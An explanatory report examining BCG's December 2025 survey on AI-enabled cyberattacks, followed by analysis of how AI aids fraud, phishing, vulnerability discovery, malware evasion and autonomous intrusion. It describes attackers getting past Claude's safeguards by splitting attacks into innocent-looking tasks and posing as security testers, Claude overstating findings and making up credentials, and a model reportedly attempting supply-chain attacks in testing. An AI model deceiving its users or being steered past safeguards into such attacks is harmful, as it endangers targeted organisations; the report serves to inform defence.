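# BCG's report on AI-driven cyberattacks and corporate defences

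## What did BCG publish, and what did it find?

On 18 December 2025, the American management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published *AI Is Raising the Stakes in Cybersecurity*, a report on how attackers use artificial intelligence (AI) against companies and how companies defend themselves. The report is based on a survey of 500 senior leaders in various industries and regions. According to BCG, 60% of companies believe they experienced an AI-powered cyberattack in the past year, but only 7% have deployed AI-enabled defence tools. BCG's main conclusion, based on these figures, is that attackers are adopting AI faster than the companies they attack.

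An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which the attacker used AI for at least one step, such as writing a fraudulent email or searching a program for flaws. Surveys seldom define the term more precisely, and BCG uses "AI-powered" and "AI-enabled" interchangeably. AI-enabled defence means security tools that use AI to prevent, detect or respond to attacks, though surveys differ on which tools count.

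### Publication and authorship

The report consists of a short article on BCG's website and a slideshow. BCG refers readers to the slideshow for the full survey results. In the accompanying press release, BCG names two coauthors: Vanessa Lyon, global director of the firm's Center for Leadership in Cyber Strategy, and Shoaib Yousuf, a managing director and partner. The article ends with thanks to Nora Altwaijri and Rameez Hashmi for help with the analysis and writing.

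BCG's press release, *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Outpacing Defense Capabilities* (2025), is dated 18 December 2025, though many accounts date the report to January 2026. African news outlets covered it that month. Creamer Media's *60% of African companies faced AI-enabled attacks* appeared on 6 January, and Okonji's *AI-driven Cyber Threats Outpacing Africa’s Defence Capabilities*, which opens with the words "A new report", appeared on 8 January. Both articles quote BCG directors in Casablanca and give African percentages that the December release lacks, so BCG probably issued a separate African version in the new year. A Middle Eastern version followed, after the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

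Press coverage changed a few details. The Guardian Nigeria's headline, *60 per cent of African firms suffer cyberattacks as threats surge*, presents a belief as something that happened and doesn't mention AI. Creamer Media attributes a ranking of future threats to the 50 African executives in the survey, but its percentages are exactly those BCG gives for all 500 leaders.

BCG has a commercial interest in the subject. Its Center for Leadership in Cyber Strategy draws on the firm's cybersecurity and risk experts to advise executives, and BCG promises at the foot of the release that the center will help them "cut through technical complexity and fear-driven narratives". A consulting firm could also help with the work the report recommends to boards. BCG chose which numbers to put in the headline, and it gains if boards find them alarming. That doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a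 reason to look closely at how BCG obtained them.

### The headline figures

| Result | Share | Wording and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Believe their company experienced an AI-enabled attack in the past year | 60% | A belief, not a count of confirmed attacks |
| Rank AI cyber threats among their organisation's top three risks | 53% | Share of executives |
| Have deployed AI-enabled defence tools | 7% | No definition in the article or release |
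| Plan to deploy such tools | 88% | No deadline in the article or release |
| Have raised cybersecurity budgets significantly because of AI | 5% | "Significantly" is a high bar: more than 75% in the Middle Eastern version |
| Find it difficult to hire people with AI-cybersecurity skills | 69% | Share of companies |
| Advanced AI-enabled defence tools | 25% | Share of tools in the release, of companies in some coverage |

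BCG uses "companies" and "executives" interchangeably, but each leader probably answered for one company. If so, and if all 500 answered every question and BCG did not weight the answers, the 7% is 35 companies and the 5% is 25. If the companies that have deployed AI defences do not overlap with those that plan to, the two groups make up 95% of the sample, so hardly any company surveyed had decided against using AI in defence.

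The last row is the hardest to interpret. In the release, a quarter of existing AI-enabled defence tools "are considered advanced", but BCG does not explain who judged them or by what standard. Creamer Media reports that a quarter of companies consider the existing tools advanced. In Arabian Reseller's *BCG: Over 70% of Middle East Firms Prioritize AI for Cybersecurity*, the regional figure of 32% is the share of firms that operate advanced, widely adopted and proven solutions. These figures measure three different things, namely how many tools are considered advanced, how many companies consider the tools advanced, and how many companies use advanced tools.

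BCG also asked respondents which AI threats would be most critical to their organisations over the next two years. Financial fraud came first (43%), followed by social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, information or money (39%). Next came the use of AI to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use (28%), and malware that learns to evade defences (26%). BCG adds that healthcare and government are among the most vulnerable sectors, but its release gives no figures for them.

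### BCG's argument and its advice

BCG's thesis is that "Offense is scaling faster than organizations are modernizing their defenses." BCG argues that cybersecurity was always an unequal contest, and that AI has made it more so by letting attackers automate large parts of the kill chain, the sequence of stages in an attack from researching the target to stealing or damaging data. Attackers can search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, write more convincing phishing messages (which pretend to come from someone the recipient trusts), and produce deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or audio that imitate a real person).

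BCG gives three examples. A multinational engineering firm lost $25 million after a deepfake video of its chief financial officer deceived employees. A telecom provider was fined $1 million after attackers used a cloned voice in election-related robocalls. A healthcare provider had to delay surgery because of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. BCG names none of the three organisations. It calls the ransomware attack "AI-enabled" in the article but does not explain there or in the release what part AI played, so this case supports the argument less than the other two do.

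BCG then describes three changes that it says make the old defences inadequate. Companies now run AI systems of their own, which need protection like any other asset. Attackers can use AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with software tools and little human direction. Deepfakes and cloned voices have weakened security checks that depend on recognising a person. Lyon concludes in the release that defenders must "meet autonomy with autonomy".

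Much of BCG's argument is that companies are adopting defences more slowly than attacks are increasing in number or quality. A single survey cannot show this, because it measures only how many companies had a given tool when they answered. Neither the article nor the release gives earlier figures for comparison, so the claim that the gap "continues to widen" needs support from elsewhere.

As for why companies lag, BCG lists flat budgets, scarce talent, executives who see AI as a matter for the IT department, immature products and uncertainty about regulation. Its remedy begins with a division of labour between the chief executive, who should put AI and cybersecurity on the board's agenda, and the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's cybersecurity, who should speed up the deployment of AI tools. Four recommendations follow:

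1. Obtain a mandate from the board to deal with AI-related cyber risk, and fund it accordingly.
2. Deploy AI in defence where it reduces risk fastest.
3. Secure the AI systems that the company itself is building.
4. Build a security architecture with several vendors, so that the company can change its defences quickly.

The Middle Eastern version is more specific. Arabian Reseller reports that, for the first recommendation, BCG asks for clear ownership and measurable targets. Its suggestions for the second include using AI to rank alerts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors a company's systems and responds to alerts. The third covers AI models and the data that feed them. Two kinds of attack are particularly relevant to this third recommendation. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows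 them. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that the system learns from or looks up, to change its behaviour.

BCG's fourth recommendation, to avoid depending on one vendor, partly conflicts with its other research. BCG argues that such dependence creates blind spots, and that a company with several vendors can add new capabilities quickly. But in August 2026 it reported that most CISOs had already consolidated their vendors in 18 of the 24 product categories it tracks, and that buyers clearly prefer fewer vendors. A company can cut its suppliers from thirty to five and still avoid depending on one, but many companies are reducing the diversity that BCG advises them to keep, often to save money or to make their systems simpler to run.

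### Whom BCG asked

In the article and the release, BCG discloses little about the 500 leaders surveyed. They were senior and came from several industries and regions, and Okonji reports that 50 were in Africa. Neither text includes the survey dates, the recruitment method, the respondents' job roles, their company sizes, the number of respondents per country, any weighting or the exact question wording. BCG refers readers to the slideshow for the full results.

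These details affect what the percentages mean. A sample of BCG's own clients, for instance, would probably contain too many large companies that already buy security advice. A finance director and a CISO could also give different answers about the same company, because one may know of tools and incidents that the other doesn't.

Chance is a smaller problem. The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for luck in the choice of respondents. For a random sample of 500, at 95% confidence, it is about 4 percentage points either way on the 60% and about 2 points on the 7%, so luck could not explain the gap. But this calculation assumes random selection and does not account for an unrepresentative sample or for leaders who misjudge what happened to their companies.

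The regional figures are much less reliable. With 50 African respondents, the margin of error on 60% grows to about 14 points, so the range is 46% to 74%. That range includes the global result and overlaps with the "more than 70%" that Arabian Reseller gives for the Middle East. Okonji reports that 3% of African companies had raised budgets significantly and 29% had advanced tools, but no whole number of people out of 50 comes to either percentage. Either fewer than 50 people answered those questions, or BCG weighted the answers, or the sample was not exactly 50. BCG also says the Middle East leads the world in advanced defences, but its 32% is only three points above Africa's 29%, a small difference given the margin of error.

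### BCG's related surveys

BCG has published three other surveys relevant to the same questions, two of them with GLG, a research firm that mainly serves the financial industry.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISO Survey 3.0, with GLG | Conducted May 2025, published 30 July 2025 | About 300 | CISOs |
| *AI Is Raising the Stakes in Cybersecurity* | Published 18 December 2025 | 500 | Senior leaders, 50 of them in Africa |
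| CISO Survey 4.0, with GLG | Conducted March 2026, published August 2026 | 302 | CISOs |
| *Attackers Have Found a New Target* | Published 8 December 2026 | 1,000 | Senior leaders worldwide |

The two CISO surveys continue a series that includes similar studies from 2023 and 2024. *AI Creates New Cyber Risks. It Can Help Resolve Them, Too* (Holstege, O’Niell and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to the 2025 survey came from a range of markets, company sizes and industries, and that BCG sorted them by the maturity of their security. BCG's private equity practice took part in that survey, and the article advises investors in security companies as well as the companies that buy from them. The 2026 round also ends with a message to investors that AI is increasing demand for security products.

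BCG has disclosed more about the method of the 2026 CISO survey. BCG's slideshow on the survey, *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), gives the wording of several questions and the number of respondents for some charts. Only 70 respondents answered the question about controls for AI systems, and one comparison is between just 18 companies with many such controls and 26 with few.

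In that survey, 89% of the CISOs reported AI-enabled attacks in the previous 12 months, compared with 60% of senior leaders who believed in late 2025 that they had experienced one. Part of the difference may be a real increase. But BCG asked the two groups different questions, and a CISO's team deals with attacks every day, while a leader in another department hears mostly about the serious ones. Some of the 500 senior leaders may also have been CISOs, which would make the groups harder to compare. The 2026 question also covered shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without their company's approval, as well as outside attacks.

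BCG announced its newest survey in *Attackers Have Found a New Target* (2026). The survey is closer in design to the 2025 report, since it again drew on senior leaders, this time twice as many. It also covers attacks on companies' own AI systems. On defence, EconoTimes' *BCG Survey Flags Attacks on AI Systems as Defensive Programs Remain Limited* (2026) gives the share of organisations with funded programmes against AI-powered attacks, which is a different measure from the share that have deployed AI tools. A company can pay for such a programme before it has installed anything, or install an AI product out of its ordinary security budget without having a programme.

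## How does AI help an attacker?

A cyberattack takes a lot of work, much of it requiring scarce skills. AI can make that work cheaper or faster, let less skilled people do it, or let one group attack many targets at once. Most of the public evidence comes from AI developers, who can see what their customers ask models to do, and from laboratories that test models on simulated networks.

### The kill chain, stage by stage

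Security specialists divide the kill chain in various ways. A simple version has five stages:

| Stage | What the attacker does | What AI mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Picks targets and looks for ways in | Scale: one group can examine many targets at once |
| Preparation | Builds malware, fake websites and messages | Skill and cost: the attacker needs fewer programmers and translators |
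| Entry | Deceives an employee, uses a stolen password or exploits a flaw | Speed and scale: AI can run many attempts in parallel |
| Movement | Goes from the first machine to more valuable ones | Skill: AI can make sense of an unfamiliar network |
| Theft or damage | Copies or encrypts data and demands payment | Cost: AI can sort stolen data that people would have to read |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes recent cases from all five stages. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A French-speaking activist working alone used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. A group used a single stolen key to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems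 in about three hours. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login data for more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary criminals do.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a broader picture, based on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Preparation was the most common use, with 67% of the accounts using Claude to develop malware and 65% using it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, the specialists' name for the movement stage.

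So far, AI has mostly helped attackers before they enter a network, but that may be changing. In the second half of the year, attackers asked for help less often with malware and phishing, and more often with listing a victim's accounts and extracting data automatically. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues concede better detection may explain part of that rise. They also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic cannot see what the same people did with other companies' models or models running on their own computers.

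### Financial fraud

Financial fraud came first in BCG's ranking of future threats, at 43%. Many frauds depend on a long conversation that wins the victim's trust. Bulk email made the first message easy to send decades ago, but a person still had to answer everyone who replied. A language model can write those answers.

The largest case in Anthropic's 2026 report is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages. Writing that many messages by hand would have taken about 350 people, each writing one a minute for eight hours a day.

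The studio still hired people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. Claude's safeguards did little to stop the scheme because the studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nobody could have told from a single conversation that users were paying under false pretences.

Anthropic gives no figures for the studio's costs or income, but the volumes allow a worked example. A fraud pays when the share of targets who fall for it, multiplied by the average sum each one loses, exceeds the cost of approaching one target. Suppose that:

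- the fraudster sends 2.36 million messages to 25,000 people, or about 94 each, as in the dating case;
- a hired writer earns $3 an hour and sends 60 messages in that time, so each message costs 5 cents;
- an AI message costs 0.2 cents;
- one target in 200 pays, and loses $200.

| | Hired writers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all messages | $118,000 | $4,720 |
| Income from 125 victims | $25,000 | $25,000 |
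| Result | Loss of $93,000 | Profit of $20,280 |
| Share of targets who must pay to break even | 2.4%, or 1 in 42 | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,059 |

Under these assumptions, a fraud that would lose money with human writers makes money with AI. If AI were half as persuasive and deceived only one target in 400, income would fall to $12,500, which is still well above the cost. The fraudster can also afford to target people with less money and small firms that were previously not worth researching.

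The example leaves out advertising, payment fees, the hired video callers and the risk of arrest. Success rates would also fall if many fraudsters did the same and the public grew warier. Some attackers, though, pay nothing for AI. Anthropic found that the activist who attacked websites ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a paying customer's software access to a model.

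There is therefore good evidence of large-scale AI-run fraud, but the dating apps targeted consumers. BCG's executives were presumably more worried about fake invoices and impersonated managers, like the deepfake that cost an engineering firm $25 million. The cost argument applies to those frauds too, although a few large thefts don't show how common such frauds are.

### Social engineering

Social engineering came second, at 39%. It overlaps with fraud, since many frauds begin with deception, and it can also give attackers access to a company's network. Besides producing deepfakes, AI can write fluently in the victim's language and gather personal details that make a message believable.

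A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to automate much of its phishing. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The agents chose and registered web addresses, set up the computers that sent the phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the group took mail records from at least eight.

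In another case, AI supplied a skill the attackers lacked. A China-based operation aimed to recruit people in Syria as part of its surveillance of Uyghurs, but its operator spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, in the role of an expert consultant, checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused several of the most serious requests, including one for covert interrogation.

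Neither case shows that AI-written messages deceive more people than human-written ones. Testing that would require a controlled trial in which researchers send both kinds of message to similar groups and compare how many people respond. An AI developer's records cannot replace such a trial, because the developer sees the request for a phishing email but seldom learns how many recipients clicked. Heavier use of AI for phishing also doesn't seem to distinguish the most dangerous attackers, since Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts asked for help with targeted phishing about equally often.

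Deception and stolen logins would be serious threats even without AI, which may be one reason executives ranked social engineering so high. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a roundup of research released around the Black Hat security conference, reports that identity or access rights featured in 75% of completed investigations. Overall, it finds that AI speeds up familiar methods of attack without replacing them.

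### Vulnerability discovery and Claude Mythos

Faster vulnerability discovery is the best documented of the four threats, though only 28% of the executives BCG surveyed named it. Researchers can count the flaws a model finds, check that they are real and give different models the same test. The executives answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By August, BCG was citing such models as a change in the economics of attack.

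After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to crash a program, steal data or take control. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding zero-days. The Anthropic team put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, beginning with the files most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

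The team says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws this way, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also found several dozen other flaws. As with fraud, attackers can afford many failed attempts when each one is cheap.

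To test exploit development, the team used flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This second ability, developing exploits, worried Anthropic more. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the greatest concern was that the model could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

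Outsiders could not check most of these findings in April, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret until they were fixed. Anthropic hired security contractors to review the model's reports. In a sample of 198 reports, the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time.

The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and treated the two abilities separately. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

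Epoch AI was less sure about progress in finding vulnerabilities. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations search their own software with Mythos, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several AI scanners, so earlier models had probably found most of the detectable flaws.

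Other evidence suggests that finding software flaws no longer depends on one exceptional model. THE Journal reports that NOVA, an automated system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. Of these flaws, 99.4% were previously unreported, and about 40% were of high or critical severity.

The people who ran these searches all meant to get the flaws fixed, and defenders can use the same models to repair their software before anyone attacks it. But attackers have begun searching too. Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose AI agents looked for flaws around the clock, even when the operators were away. One automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. In its own laboratory, the group also confirmed several previously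 unknown flaws in a major security product. It used Claude models less capable than Mythos.

### Malware that adapts

Malware that learns to evade defences came fourth, at 26%, and has the least evidence behind it. This is partly because BCG's term, "self-learning malware", suggests a program that changes its own behaviour inside a victim's computer. In the best public case, AI agents rebuild the malware from outside.

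Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. Security products often recognise malware by features found in earlier samples, so a newly detected tool becomes much less useful and its makers must spend time changing it. The group had automated this work. Its agents checked whether security products were detecting the malware. If so, they modified and retested it until it was no longer detected, then prepared the new version for use.

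Detection used to create extra work for attackers, and automation removes much of it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. It gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware stayed undetected. Security teams can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying thousands of files at night, which is harder to disguise by rewriting code.

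In the study by Guru and colleagues, 84% of the banned accounts used Claude for some form of evasion, more than for any other purpose. But the newest models have improved least at evasion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing firm Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100% with the newer model, while the rate on evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

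### A documented case of autonomous attack

BCG also warns of attacks that run through many steps "without human oversight". The best-known case nearly fits that description. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

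The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run software. It divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also used social engineering on Claude, telling it that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
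|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and set up the deception |
| Research | Mapped several organisations' systems at once | Gave general direction |
| Entry | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the result and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Movement | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
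| Theft | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Records | Documented the whole operation | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

The times come from two examples in Anthropic's report, a break-in and a database theft. Overall, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, it made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type. The attackers relied mostly on free security tools that anyone can download, and they built the system that connected those tools to Claude.

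Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

People still chose the victims, approved the dangerous steps and corrected errors, but this took them only minutes while Claude ran for hours. One operator could therefore supervise several break-ins at once. The attackers succeeded against only a handful of 30 targets, but the harm could still be serious because the victims included government agencies.

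Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which benefits from being seen as vigilant and from demand for its models in cyber defence. It named no victims. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it does not explain in detail how it weighed a human decision against an hour of automated scanning.

The group used 30 techniques, and Guru and colleagues note that dozens of medium-risk attackers had a similar range. It differed from them in having a system that linked the steps of an attack together. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, had adopted this way of working. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

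### What independent tests measure

Laboratory tests can measure an AI model's autonomy more directly than its developer can by reconstructing it from a criminal's account. The main public source of these measurements is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The institute estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

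The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would increase it almost sixfold in a year. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

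The exact numbers are uncertain. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or longer, and the newest models did so well on those that the test could hardly measure their limits. The institute also capped how much text each model could process per task so that it could compare results over time, which made the models look weaker than they are.

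A second kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into step by step. In spring 2026, the institute's two ranges represented small company networks with no active defences, and the model began with access to the network. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

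The institute then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve it every time, but the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of these newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help.

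Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Several conditions helped the model: the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target, and a criminal using the public version of the model would first have to get past its safeguards.

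Irregular found a similar limit in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, meaning systems with strong protections throughout. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own rating. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model is OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help. Gooding also reports that the model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have tested the model on systems that Irregular did not.

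The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day it came out. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency says that progress in the best models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

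How soon criminals can freely use such abilities depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found these models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By 2026 the gap had narrowed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The institute cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

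## How does anyone know that an attack used AI?

An AI developer can read what an attacker typed into its model, but a victim sees only what arrives, such as an email, a phone call, a login with a valid password or a screen of locked files. BCG's 60% figure comes from people on the victims' side, so its reliability depends on how well they can tell an attack that used AI from one that didn't.

BCG states the finding with varying confidence. At the top of its release, BCG writes that 60% of companies "may have faced" AI-enabled attacks in the past year, and a few lines later that they "believe they experienced" one. In the article, BCG writes that about 60% of leaders believe they "have already encountered" such an attack, without specifying a period. Hamid Maher, who heads BCG's Tech Hub in Africa, left out the qualification when speaking about African businesses. The Guardian Nigeria quotes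 him as saying, "More than half have faced AI-enabled attacks in the last year."

A survey of executives can measure only whether they believe their companies have faced an AI-enabled attack, so "believe" is the accurate word for its results. Almost any company "may" have faced one, but nobody can state that it did unless someone has examined the attack and found evidence of AI.

### What an attack leaves behind

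Most of an attacker's work with AI happens before anything reaches the victim. A fraudster can ask a chatbot for a fake invoice and paste it into an ordinary email. The email's headers record which servers it passed through, but not who or what wrote the text.

| What the victim has | Possible sign of AI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An email | Fluent, personal text; occasionally a stray line from a chatbot's reply | A good writer, a translator or a template (a stray chatbot line is stronger evidence) |
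| A phone or video call | Odd rhythm, or lips out of step with the words | A human impersonator or a bad connection |
| Malicious code | Very tidy structure and full comments; instructions to a language model inside the program | A careful programmer (embedded instructions are much stronger evidence) |
| Network logs | Many different actions in quick succession, at all hours | Ordinary scripts, or several people working in shifts |

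A person may have written a flawless phishing email, since some criminals wrote well even when bad spelling gave many phishing emails away. Signs of AI writing don't show that an email is an attack either, because honest companies now use AI for their own emails. Software for detecting AI-written text also sometimes flags human writing and misses AI writing, especially in something as short as an email.

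Phone calls are hard to judge because companies often have no recording. If the supposed caller later denies making the call, the company knows that someone impersonated them, but not whether the impersonator used AI or mimicked the voice unaided.

Code gives better evidence when the malware itself uses a language model, because the program must then contain instructions for the model and a way to connect to it. Even so, investigators can mistake research for an attack. In 2025 the security company ESET found such a program, and one of its researchers took it for a live threat. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that it came from New York University. ESET maintained that it had still found the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program did use AI, but the samples came from researchers, not from an attack on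 a company.

A high rate of requests in network logs doesn't show that an attack used AI. Claude made several requests per second in the 2025 espionage campaign, but ordinary scanning programs have worked faster than that for decades. The attackers also used mostly free security tools, so much of what their victims could see was probably the familiar output of those tools.

More generally, victims struggle to tell whether an attack used AI because AI mostly speeds up familiar methods. The security company Sophos (2026) finds only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. If that pattern holds, the victim of an AI-enabled attack will usually find much the same evidence as any other victim. One attacker that Sophos tracks used AI agents to work on ways past security software, trying new versions faster than a human developer could have done. A company attacked this way would find the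 version that worked, but could not tell from it how many others the agents had discarded, or how quickly.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives two more examples. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The attacker got in with stolen passwords, so each break-in could have looked like a normal login. The other case, from June, is a malware-testing laboratory run by AI agents, similar to the one Sophos describes and possibly the same one. GAO took both cases from industry reporting, so it too depended on what companies chose to publish.

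Good evidence tends to come from the attacker's side, in an AI developer's records, a seized computer, messages between accomplices or a confession. Guru and colleagues, who worked from Anthropic's records, also shared some of their results with the telecom company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, so the report's evidence about AI came from a developer as well as from breaches.

Investigators who study break-ins see less AI than executives report. According to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes found that people at keyboards still carried out most intrusions in 2025, although it also saw the first confirmed attacks directed by AI that year. The executives may still be right, because a person at a keyboard can use a chatbot without leaving any sign of it in the victim's logs.

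### The $25 million video call

BCG's three examples are a test of how much anyone can establish about a particular attack. Its description of the engineering firm matches Arup, a British company with an office in Hong Kong.

Early in 2024 a finance employee in that office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, according to the Hong Kong police. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

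The evidence that AI was used in the fraud is fairly strong. The police concluded that the fraudsters had built the fakes from public video and audio of the people they impersonated, and Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the fraud involved fake voices and images. Both had access to the evidence, but their public statements did not include a technical analysis of the video that others could check, so outsiders have to take their word for it.

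AI also seems to have been decisive, because the employee doubted the written message until the deepfake showed familiar faces. But a fraud of this size doesn't require AI. In 2016 the Austrian aircraft-parts maker FACC lost more than €40 million to fraudsters who impersonated its chief executive by email. A company that defended itself only against deepfakes could still lose as much to an ordinary message.

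### The election robocalls

The second example is much better documented because the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated it with subpoenas and interviews. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received calls with a recorded message in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It encouraged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November.

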